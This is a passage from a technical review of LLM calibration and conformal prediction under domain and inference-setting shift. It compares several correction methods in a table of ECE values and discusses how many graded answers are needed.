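If only the mixture of questions has changed, the developer can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the graded questions that are most common in the new domain. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that bases the weights on similarity of meaning. When the subject changed on MMLU, its sets contained the right answer more often than those of the standard method. Reweighting helps little, however, if no graded question resembles the new ones.

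The guarantee can fail even when the domain stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the models and tasks the same and changed only settings such as the sampling temperature and numerical precision. Across eight models and four benchmarks, tests that used the same settings as calibration could substantially overstate how often the prediction sets would contain the right answer in use. Reweighting the questions cannot fix this, because the questions have not changed.

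### What each correction needs from the new domain

The table sorts the methods by what they need from the new domain. "Before" is the ECE of the uncorrected confidence in the same study. That confidence is either self-reported or based on token probabilities.

| Needed from the new domain | Method and test | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Temperature from Alpaca, multiple choice | 0.06–0.34 | 0.06–0.27 |
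| Nothing | RLCR, mathematics to eight other sets | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Nothing | RLCR after CalibSFT, same sets | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Nothing | CALIBER 7B, mathematics to TriviaQA | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Nothing | CALIBER 7B, mathematics to SimpleQA | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Nothing | CoCal, mathematics to five factual sets | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Nothing | Agreement, from one question-answering set to another | 0.29 | 0.16 |
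| Unlabelled questions | Agreement, within each question-answering set | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Graded answers | Two-stage correction with grades, same sets | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Graded answers | Temperature from similar questions, multiple choice | 0.06–0.34 | 0.02–0.06 |

Most rows cover different models and questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The three rows with an initial ECE of 0.29, from Zollo and colleagues, can be compared more fairly because they use the same models and question sets. A correction learned on another question set removed almost half the error. Using unlabelled questions from the target set removed more than half, and using graded answers removed nearly four fifths.

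Even 100 graded answers are useful. If a model is right about half the time, they give its accuracy with a standard error of 5 percentage points. That is enough to detect the overconfidence that CALIBER left on SimpleQA, but not to correct each level of confidence separately, since five levels with 20 answers each would have standard errors of about 11 points.
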